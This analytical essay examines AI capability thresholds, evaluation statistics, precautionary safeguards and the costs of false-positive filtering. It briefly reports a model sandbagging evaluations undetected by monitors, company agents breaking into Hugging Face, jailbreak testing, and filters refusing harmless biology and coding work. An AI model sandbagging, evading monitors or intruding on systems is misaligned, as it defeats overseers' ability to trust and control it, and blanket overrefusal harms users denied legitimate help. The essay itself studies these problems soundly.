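| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 0.26 to 0.88 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the models is uncertain. If both Mythos checkpoints had the same true success rate, near one half, a gap of at least three completions would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. A second AISI simulation, "Cooling Tower", gives better evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one could not complete it.

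### A trigger that fires on one success

Anterola and colleagues base their lowest cyber threshold on this test. A model crosses it when its completion rate is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero. Each attempt gets 100 million tokens and fixed supporting software, and the number of attempts is registered in advance. They worded the threshold this way so that the result wouldn't depend on a single noisy attempt.

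The rule does not achieve that. With one success in *n* attempts, the lower end of the interval is

1 − 0.975^(1/*n*),

which is above zero however large *n* is. For 1 success in 10 it is 0.0025. Any single success therefore triggers the safeguards, just as if nobody had calculated an interval.

The outcome also depends heavily on how many attempts the testers make. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent would trigger the rule 10 per cent of the time in ten attempts, and 63 per cent of the time in a hundred. A model with a true rate of 5 per cent would fail to trigger it 60 per cent of the time in ten attempts.

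One alternative is to require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5 per cent. Three completions in ten would be enough and two would not, so both Mythos checkpoints would cross the threshold, but GPT-5.5 would cross it only on its May score. Anterola and colleagues avoided this kind of cut-off because they would have had to defend the number. Acting on a single success is also reasonable, because a model without the ability is very unlikely to get through 32 steps by luck. A faulty run is more likely than luck to mislead testers. For example, someone may have misconfigured the network, or the model may have found a short cut. Testers can check for this by reading the record of the attempt.

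The claims about models that never completed the attack are less secure. Anterola and colleagues list success rates below 0.05 for models that failed 10 or 15 times, but the intervals extend to 0.31 for 10 failures and 0.22 for 15. For two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, AISI made only five attempts with the full 100 million tokens. Five failures are consistent with any success rate up to 0.52.

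The number of steps completed is better evidence that these models were some way off. Opus 4.5 averaged 11 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, while the first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22. Partial progress can show how far a model is from a threshold even when every attempt fails.

### Ruling out the next level

AISI's network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing a run there does not show that a model can attack a well-protected company. OpenAI's Critical level concerns hardened systems, so OpenAI needed other evidence to rule it out for GPT-5.5.

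OpenAI gave the model widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, and a large computing budget. In research campaigns lasting several days, the model found credible memory flaws, some of which gave it limited control over the program, but it never turned them into a complete, working attack. OpenAI's testers concluded that it was good at searching for flaws but poor at judging which ones to pursue and how to exploit them. That conclusion is more informative than a count of failures because it identifies what the model still lacks.

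OpenAI also ran 15 network scenarios of its own, with 16 attempts at each, and counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once. GPT-5.5 passed 14. Of the two earlier models, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 and the later GPT-5.4 passed 11, failing a firewall scenario that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed. GPT-5.4 may have failed it by chance rather than because it had lost an ability. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts at a scenario has a 56 per cent chance of passing it in 16 attempts, so two equally capable models can easily get different results.

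It is easier to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold when its score is far below the level of concern. In a biology test from the same system card, models had to distinguish proteins that bind to a target from very similar ones that don't. OpenAI set the level of concern at 50 per cent correct, because errors accumulate over the steps of an experiment, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent. Even if testers had underestimated its ability many times over, the conclusion would be the same. But the test covers one narrow skill, and GPT-5.4 had scored higher on it, at 3.5 per cent.

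### Why developers need a margin

Test scores are usually closer to the threshold than that, and a model may be able to do more than its score suggests. A developer therefore needs a margin between the level at which safeguards start and the level it believes to be dangerous.

Tests can underestimate a model when elicitation is weak, meaning that testers haven't got the model to show its full ability through good instructions, suitable tools or extra training. A model that refuses to answer may also look incapable. When the biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, frequent refusals limited what the group could conclude from one set of tasks. Testers can avoid part of this problem by using a version that refuses less often, which OpenAI supplied to AISI and to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But people outside the company may still discover better elicitation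 methods after release.

Computing budgets have a similar effect. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on the network attack by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of a plateau. AISI expects further improvement beyond 100 million. A result of "0 of 10" therefore applies only to the budget the testers used, and a well-funded attacker can exceed it.

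A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could do this without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI was pushing the model to evade the monitors in those tests, so the finding does not show that Astra hid any ability in its ordinary evaluations. It does weaken the assurance that monitoring would have revealed such behaviour. Running more trials would not help, because a model that fails deliberately can fail 59 trials as easily as ten.

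Finally, models improve between tests. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded both trends. Even a new checkpoint of an existing model can change the result, as happened with Mythos Preview.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the size of margin this requires. If *t* is the number of months between tests, *d* is the doubling time and *e* is how many times longer a task the model could complete with better elicitation, then

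alert level = dangerous level / (*e* × 2^(*t*/*d*)).

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can reliably complete tasks that take a human expert 40 hours, and better elicitation would let it complete tasks 50% longer. If tests are run every six months and the length of tasks models can complete doubles every eight months, safeguards should start when the model can complete tasks of about 16 hours in testing. If that length doubles every 4.7 months, they should start at about 11 hours.

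All these inputs except the doubling times are invented, but the 11-hour alert level would still be hard to test for in practice. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. The suite could not distinguish a model that had just reached the alert level from one far beyond it.

### Forms of margin

Developers build margins into their policies in several ways. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 set an early-warning level on its tests, called an "alert threshold", which was meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Its newer tracked level serves a similar purpose. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold.

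Another way to leave margin is to limit how far a model can develop between tests. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new evaluations after any major breakthrough, or whenever effective compute (computing power combined with improvements in algorithms) had more than doubled. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that nobody knows whether this is frequent enough, since a dangerous ability might appear after a 1.5-fold increase. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay, but it gives the writers' own views, not MIRI's.

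The alert level and the retest interval depend on each other. A developer that tests every month can set its alert level closer to the dangerous level than one that tests twice a year. If a developer publishes only one of them, outsiders can't judge the size of the margin.

The third form, precautionary activation, reverses the burden of proof. An inconclusive test is enough to bring the extra safeguards into force, whereas a rule that requires a demonstrated crossing would leave the model without them. As a result, some harmless models will be restricted.

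### Precautionary activation in practice

In May 2025, Anthropic applied a stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model required them. At the time, its policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the protections because it could no longer rule out this ability, as it had for earlier models.

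In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI was preparing for the same decision. It set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although the company said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same approach to GPT-5 in August.

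The first such decision in cybersecurity came in February 2026, when OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High, again as a precaution. It also treated GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as High, and was still "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology when it released them later in 2026. Once the safeguards are in place, a developer has less need to establish whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a temporary precaution can become the normal arrangement.

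Astra is different because OpenAI first took precautions and then concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. When it announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out that level, OpenAI tightened network access and the protection of the model's files, extended monitoring to all uses in which Astra acted as an agent, and paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. It reached its conclusion on September 1.

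Much of the protection inside the company therefore began because OpenAI acted as a precaution. If it had waited for proof, Astra's developers could have kept using the model for more than three weeks without the stricter controls. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that some of the changes had a different cause: the company had already introduced strict controls on training and testing after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

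### The evidence that Astra was Critical

A different kind of evidence from GPT-5.5's settled whether Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra first scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. A perfect score can mean that a model saw the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra took control of the program much more often than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

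Experts then directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that began when the browser opened a web page file. The attack escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to contain hostile code, and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. GPT-5.5 had not built a complete attack, and the testers' doubts about GPT-5.5's judgement no longer applied to Astra, which could.

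These successes are much stronger evidence that Astra has the ability than any number of failures would have been that it doesn't. A working attack on a real browser shows that the ability exists, whatever the success rate. It's unclear whether the evidence fits the wording of the threshold, which requires such attacks in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI describes two hardened targets in its announcement but doesn't say how many others the experts tried or how often Astra failed.

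An outside test by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, supports part of the finding. Irregular's report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices with no planted flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Medium | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |
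| Hard | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |

Astra found new flaws in a widely used database and in a common browser, although Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. The company concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

This appears to conflict with OpenAI's account of a complete attack on a hardened browser. The two groups used different targets and settings, and neither published enough detail to show whether they mean the same thing by "hardened". Both sets of results show a large increase in ability. The "Critical" rating went beyond that evidence and was a cautious judgement.

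### A laboratory trial in biology

Biology has no test equivalent to a working attack on a browser, because researchers cannot ethically ask people to build a weapon. They use harmless laboratory tasks instead. In a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus, with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. Among those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

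The trial gives no sign that AI helped novices to finish, but so few people finished that it can't exclude a sizeable effect. Only 4 of 77 people finished with AI, and 5 of 76 without it. A standard 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI might have cut the success rate to a fifth or nearly tripled it. That range includes the doubling that Anterola and colleagues suggest as a biological threshold. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

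It is more informative about absolute success. The 95 per cent interval for the success rate of people with AI extends only to about 13 per cent, so we can be fairly confident that most novices would have failed at this work even with the models of the time. This is useful evidence that those models were below a threshold based on whether a typical novice can succeed. Doubling a small chance of success might still matter for a threshold based on expected harm, if many people tried.

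The result also covers only the models the participants used, and developers had released stronger ones by the time it appeared. A trial like this can check whether a past precaution was necessary, but it's too slow to be the only test before a release.

### How much confidence the policies imply

Collman, Rogero and Brewer think the companies' policies have a more basic fault. They reviewed five policies in force in early 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that these treated a model's measured ability as its actual ability. For example, a policy might say that certain protections apply to models that "reach" a level, when it should say they apply to models that the company believes have reached it. Tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, so they shouldn't be used as an upper bound.

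Collman and colleagues are especially critical of how the policies treat false negatives. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could investigate an alarming result and overrule it if it proved to be a false positive, but had no comparable way to discover that a reassuring result was wrong. They also point out that abilities tend to improve together, so a model that has crossed one known threshold may have crossed others that nobody has written down, and safeguards for the first might not cover the rest.

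They want companies to publish numerical estimates of the total risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, and how often tests give false positives and false negatives. When a company says that it "cannot rule out" an ability, it should say how confident it would need to be to rule it out. The phrase might cover probabilities of both 1 per cent and 40 per cent, which might call for quite different responses.

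Part of this criticism is weaker now. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework they examined, and in the precautionary cases companies acted on uncertainty instead of treating an unproven ability as absent. But OpenAI's August announcement about Astra still gave no probability for "cannot rule out". A full estimate of the risk would rest on guesses about attackers and victims, as the cyber calculation did, and its precision could mislead. Companies could already report, without guesswork, the number of attempts, the budget and the highest success rate consistent with the results.

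Better statistics would not make the wording of the thresholds clearer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological thresholds found that companies describe the help a model must give to cross one as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without defining these words. It concluded that one evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would.

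Anthropic conceded much the same when it rewrote its own policy in February 2026, saying that its preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not say whether they had passed it. A larger laboratory trial could measure more precisely how much a model helps novices, but someone would still have to decide how much help is "significant".

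## False positives and what they cost

A developer that acts before it has proof will sometimes put heavy safeguards on a harmless model. The developer then pays for security work, monitoring and delay, and its customers get the model late or with some abilities switched off. When a filter blocks a harmless request, or a monitoring system flags a harmless account, the user bears most of the burden by losing work or access.

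Developers often restrict a model by filtering everyone's requests, so wrongly judging one model to be dangerous can lead them to block many harmless users. Even blocking a real attacker prevents no harm if the model could not have helped them.

### The cost of restricting a whole model

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the burden on a developer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Many of the Astra jobs that it paused in August could not resume until staff had moved them to better-protected systems. OpenAI gave safety research priority, but that work was delayed too. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum.

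Astra turned out to meet the Critical threshold, so by OpenAI's own assessment those precautions were not a false alarm. For earlier models that OpenAI restricted without proof, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, nobody has shown whether the safeguards were necessary, so the rate of false positives among models is unknown.

Governments can make the same kind of mistake, and Anthropic believes the US government did. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1.

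The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, users around the world lost the model for almost three weeks over an ability that other models also had. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it did train a new filter against the Amazon technique before the model returned.

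### An example with limited staff

The harm from false positives depends partly on how many flagged accounts a company's staff can review. In a hypothetical example, a company has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are dangerous, and a program scores each account on how suspicious it looks. The company can flag accounts that score above a high cut-off, A, or a lower one, B. Its staff can review 2,000 accounts.

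| | Cut-off A | Cut-off B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous accounts flagged | 50 | 70 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 4.8 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| Dangerous accounts found by reviewing flags at random | 50 | About 14 |
| Dangerous accounts found by reviewing the highest scores first | 50 | About 52 |

Moving from A to B catches 20 more dangerous accounts but flags 9,000 more harmless ones, or 450 for each extra dangerous account. If each false flag costs $20 in staff time and lost work, each extra dangerous account costs $9,000 to catch. That is worth paying to prevent a $1 million ransomware attack, but not to stop someone who was only going to send spam.

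The calculation assumes that somebody reviews every flag. With cut-off A, staff can review all 1,050 flags and find all 50 dangerous accounts. With cut-off B, there are 10,070 flags, and staff can review only a fifth of them. If they choose at random, they find about 14 of the 70 dangerous accounts. The program is more sensitive, but the company finds fewer than a third as many dangerous accounts as with cut-off A. It would need about 7,200 reviews to find 50.

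Staff can avoid this loss by reviewing the highest scores first. The first 1,050 accounts are the ones that cut-off A would have flagged, so reviewers find the same 50. They have 950 reviews left for the 9,020 accounts between the two cut-offs, and should find about two more even if they choose at random. Lowering the cut-off then does no damage, but it achieves very little without more staff. The method also relies on people making the final decision. If the company automatically bans every flagged account, the 10,000 harmless users are banned regardless of the order of the list. Being reported to the police could harm an innocent person even more than a ban.

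OpenAI's internal monitoring handles the shortage of reviewers differently. When its system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An overworked team following this rule would stop harmless work rather than miss dangerous work. That is probably the better mistake when a model can break into other companies' systems, but it means that how often harmless work is stopped depends on staffing as well as on the detector.

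### What filters achieve in practice

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on filters. It calls its own filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them on examples written to fit a list of rules. They block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In an early test of a very strict version, about 180 active participants spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would work on nearly every dangerous question in a field, and none succeeded. But *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that this version would also have refused about 44 per cent of Claude.ai traffic, which made it useless as a product.

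For the next version, the researchers decided how many harmless refusals they would accept before they chose the cut-offs. One filter read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer. The researchers tried many combinations of cut-offs for the two, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within limits such as these:

- on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, at most 0.5 percentage points more harmless refusals than without the filters;
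- on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, at most 5 points more.

The resulting system, which covered chemical weapons, refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. The researchers had also changed the training data and narrowed the subject, so the cut-off alone does not explain the improvement over 44 per cent. The improved method refused about 1.7 per cent of traffic when its rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

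*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that needs much less computation than the earlier filters. A linear probe, which is a very small calculation, scores the model's internal activity as it writes. If the score passes a low cut-off, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the two scores together determine whether to block it. The probe can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent.

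| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate filters for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073 per cent |
| One large filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038 per cent |
| Two filters, small then large | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036 per cent |
| Probe, then larger filter | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050 per cent |

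These are refusal rates, and a few of the refusals may have been correct. But nearly all traffic is harmless, so most of the refused queries were probably harmless too.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the earlier paper, a nearly eightfold drop. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the drop had causes other than the new design. The reduction in computing is much clearer. If the last generation still added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, the newest system would add less than 1 per cent.

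The gain in security is less certain than it appears in the table. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The testing rules also changed between the two rounds of testing.

Some developers publish a limit only on false negatives, the harmful requests that a model answers. xAI's risk framework, for example, sets a target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. A model that refused every question would meet this target, so customers learn little from such a limit unless the company also publishes how often its model refuses harmless requests.

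#### Summary scores and other languages

Researchers often compare filters across all possible cut-offs. At each cut-off, they work out what share of harmful prompts the filter catches and what share of its flags are correct, then plot one against the other and measure the area under the curve. A perfect filter scores 100. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to test 20 models in English and seven languages used in Southeast Asia. The average score on prompts was 5.4 to 6.1 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, with the lowest scores in Tamil and Burmese. On prompts about general safety topics, LlamaGuard-4, a widely used filter, scored 92.6 in English and 84.6 in the Southeast Asian languages.

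A developer will therefore usually have to block more harmless prompts in these languages to catch the same share of harmful ones. If it uses the English cut-off everywhere, it may give Burmese speakers weaker protection, more false refusals or both, and will not know which until it measures the errors in Burmese.

These scores also overstate how well the filters work in real use, where harmful prompts are far rarer than in the main test sets and a much larger share of flags is therefore false. Even on the same test, filters with similar summary scores can have very different false positive rates. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, compare a filter from their own chip company with the strongest open one. The two are within a point of each other on F1, which combines missed harmful prompts and false positives, but the company's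 filter flags fewer than half as many harmless prompts.

People do not always agree on which prompts are harmful. The annotators who labelled the Southeast Asian prompts disagreed about whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe. Tasawong and colleagues labelled such cases "sensitive", then counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. If they had counted sensitive prompts as harmful, some of the filters' false positives would have been correct.

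### Who gets blocked

An average refusal rate is a poor guide to how often a particular user will be refused. If refusals were random, a rate of 0.05 per cent per query would give someone who sends 100 harmless queries in a working session about a 5 per cent chance of at least one refusal. In practice, refusals are not random. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false positives was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a chemist may be refused repeatedly while most users never are.

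Fable 5 shows how large the burden can become for a particular group. Anthropic deliberately set its filters to block some requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger than for any earlier launch. The margin catches harmful requests that look almost innocent. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the filter may unlock only something harmless.

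Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a safety margin so wide that it blocked nearly all biology queries, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to delay the whole release by weeks or months while it improved the filter. Biologists and patients thus went without the model's help on most biology questions so that everyone else could use it sooner.

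Two months later Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In the company's own testing, the new filter blocked about 85 per cent fewer biology queries. Raising the cut-off alone would have let more dangerous requests through, whereas a filter that better distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives no figure for how many it misses. The filter still blocks queries on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

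There are only rough figures for Fable 5's false positives across all subjects. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports Anthropic's estimate that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The headline is misleading because the figure covers all triggers, not just greetings. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis triggered the safeguards on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its general intelligence index. Most of these triggers were presumably false positives, since the tasks are standard test questions. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.05 per cent for the newest constitutional classifiers, which is a share of single queries and comes from a different model and a narrower range of dangers.

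Programmers have also run into the filters. *False Positives*, a report in the trade publication it-daily, describes Fable 5 blocking ordinary coding work when a project's files contained words such as "vulnerable" or "hook". Anthropic concedes that the filter it added after the Amazon report flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Users can't always avoid this by wording their requests carefully. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on two other models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

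Anthropic reduces the harm from false flags by sending many blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. A user with a simple question may hardly notice. If this lowered the cost of a false flag in the invented example from $20 to $2, catching each extra dangerous account would cost $900 instead of $9,000. The saving is smaller for people who need the stronger model, and customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they switch on the fallback.

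### Astra's friction and monitoring bill

OpenAI made Astra much less willing to help with attacks. In the company's tests of jailbreaks for prohibited hacking requests, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by a factor of almost five. Part of the gap may come from the choice of prompts. Astra's system card includes a fixed set of jailbreak tests in cybersecurity and other fields, and OpenAI cautions that it designed those prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models' low scores are to be expected.

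The refusal rate on prohibited requests doesn't measure how often Astra refuses legitimate ones. OpenAI tested that separately and found Astra less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. But it tested the model without the filters and monitors used in the finished product. Before the launch, OpenAI warned that these might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to hacking. The company's safety chief, Amelia Glaese, promised to minimise the disruption, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

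A separate monitor checks for signs that Astra itself is exceeding its instructions. If it flags a task in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. If the customer is using Astra through their own software, the task stops. A false alarm can therefore take a ChatGPT or Codex user only a few seconds to clear, but it can ruin a job that a customer has left running overnight in their own software.

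Neither the September announcement nor the system card's safety overview gives the share of legitimate tasks that these safeguards interrupt. The nearest figure comes from a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That suggests fewer interruptions from the monitor, but the overview doesn't report how many of the flags were false. OpenAI could estimate this by having reviewers judge a random sample of the tasks its monitor pauses.

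In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its internal training and testing used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output (inference compute). The proportion varied widely between jobs, and it is not a share of OpenAI's total computing. The system card says only that monitoring customers' use of Astra has a "significant compute cost".

The estimate is much higher than the cost of Anthropic's newest filters partly because the monitor does more. Small detectors check all the text the model produces, and when something looks suspicious, more expensive programs check the model's reasoning and the full history of its actions. A developer that monitored $100 million worth of use at this rate would pay $20 million, whether or not the model was dangerous. A false positive about a whole model therefore keeps costing money until the developer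 lifts the safeguards.

### Letting trusted users through

Developers can reduce the false positives from a low threshold by applying it less strictly to people they have reason to trust. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but give its full power only to a limited group of testers. OpenAI intended to extend advanced access later through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic's similar Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals looser biology filters on several of its models, though its August announcement still described Fable 5 as unsuitable for professional biology.

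Trusted access helps most when many of the false positives come from a small group of users. In the invented example, suppose that 6,000 of the 9,000 extra false flags at cut-off B are on security researchers whose identity the company has checked, and that only one of the 20 extra dangerous accounts belongs to this group. The company can keep cut-off A for these researchers and use B for everyone else. It then catches 19 more dangerous accounts with 3,000 extra false flags, or about 158 false flags per dangerous account instead of 450.

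The benefit shrinks if dangerous people can pass the check. If ten of the 20 extra dangerous accounts had verified status, the company would catch only ten more, with 300 false flags for each one caught. The ten it missed might also be its most capable attackers, since vetting mainly keeps out petty criminals. Account security matters too, because a thief who takes over a verified account gets its looser filters without passing any check, which makes such accounts more attractive to steal.

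Outsiders have little evidence about how well vetted-access schemes work. Anterola and colleagues estimated that vetted access would make a powerful hacking model safe enough, but their estimate depended on guesses about how many attackers would get through. OpenAI named Daybreak Blue in its September announcement but didn't describe how it checks applicants or protects their accounts. When Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic had to shut out both American and foreign users because it had no suitable way to tell them apart.

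A developer can also sort users without asking who they are. Anthropic uses "account trust signals" to reduce false positives, and OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. This spares most users an identity check, but an error about an account affects everything its owner does with it. Someone the company wrongly considers high-risk will get repeated unjustified refusals and may never learn why.

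Formal verification lets people prove that they are legitimate, but it favours those with an employer or a university to vouch for them. Students and independent security researchers may do equally harmless work without that backing, so a low threshold will continue to harm them the most.

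## Whether lowering a model's threshold prevents more harm

Restricting harmless users is worthwhile only if it also stops harm. When a developer lowers a model-level threshold, the harm it prevents is roughly

harm prevented = *T* × *H* × *s* × *u*

Here *T* is how many months earlier the safeguards start, and *H* is the harm the model would otherwise add each month. The safeguards stop a share *s* of that harm. Some of the people they stop will then get the same help from another model or source (substitution), and *u* is the share of those stopped who won't.

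Suppose a lower threshold brings safeguards into force four months earlier on a model that would add 10 serious hacking incidents a month. The safeguards stop 60 per cent of them, and half of the blocked attackers find no other help. Then

4 × 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12,

so the developer prevents 12 of the 40 incidents. Because the factors multiply, one weak factor is enough to remove most of the benefit.

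| Change to the example | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Safeguards start one month earlier instead of four | 3 |
| The model adds one incident a month instead of ten | 1.2 |
| Attackers know a way round the safeguards, which stop only 5 per cent of the harm | 1 |
| Only 5 per cent of blocked attackers find no other help | 1.2 |
| Every factor is half as large | 0.75 |

Any of the factors can also be zero. *T* is zero if the lower threshold covers no additional models, or if the developer would have applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution. *s* is zero if the safeguards don't cover the setting in which the harm occurs.

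*H* tends to be small for the models a lower threshold adds, because they are the least capable ones it covers. In its framework of April 2025, OpenAI judged that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. If that was right, a lower threshold at the time would have prevented no severe harm, however good the safeguards.

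In the case of Astra, the real value of *T* was 25 days, or about 0.8 months, which OpenAI gained by tightening its controls before it had concluded that the model was Critical. But OpenAI had not released the model, so criminals could not have used it as customers during those days even without the new controls. Any harm prevented would have come from theft of the model, misuse by staff or the model's own behaviour, and nobody has estimated *H* for those dangers.

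### When capability jumps

Lowering a threshold changes *T* only if some model falls between the old level and the new one. Suppose three successive models complete a simulated attack in 0, 20 and 60 per cent of attempts. Thresholds of 20 per cent and 1 per cent would both catch the second and third models. So a developer could lower its threshold from 20 to 1 per cent and announce that it was twenty times stricter without adding a safeguard to any model.

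These are close to the real scores on AISI's 32-step network attack. In the table that Anterola and colleagues compiled, every model up to February 2026 scored zero. Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 0.6, came out on April 7, and the weaker GPT-5.5, which scored 0.2, followed on April 23. AISI initially gave Mythos Preview a lower score of 0.3, but a threshold of 0.3 would still have caught this first dangerous model as early as a threshold of 0.01. The 0.01 threshold would also have caught GPT-5.5 sixteen days later.

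The choice of measure mattered more than the choice of cut-off. Completion rates were still zero in February, but the average number of steps had already risen from 11 for Opus 4.5 to 16 for Opus 4.6. A threshold of 12 steps would have caught Opus 4.6 about two months before any model on the list completed the attack. This would have prevented little harm from complete network attacks, since Opus 4.6 could not complete one in the test, but it would have given the developer time to get safeguards working before a stronger model needed them.

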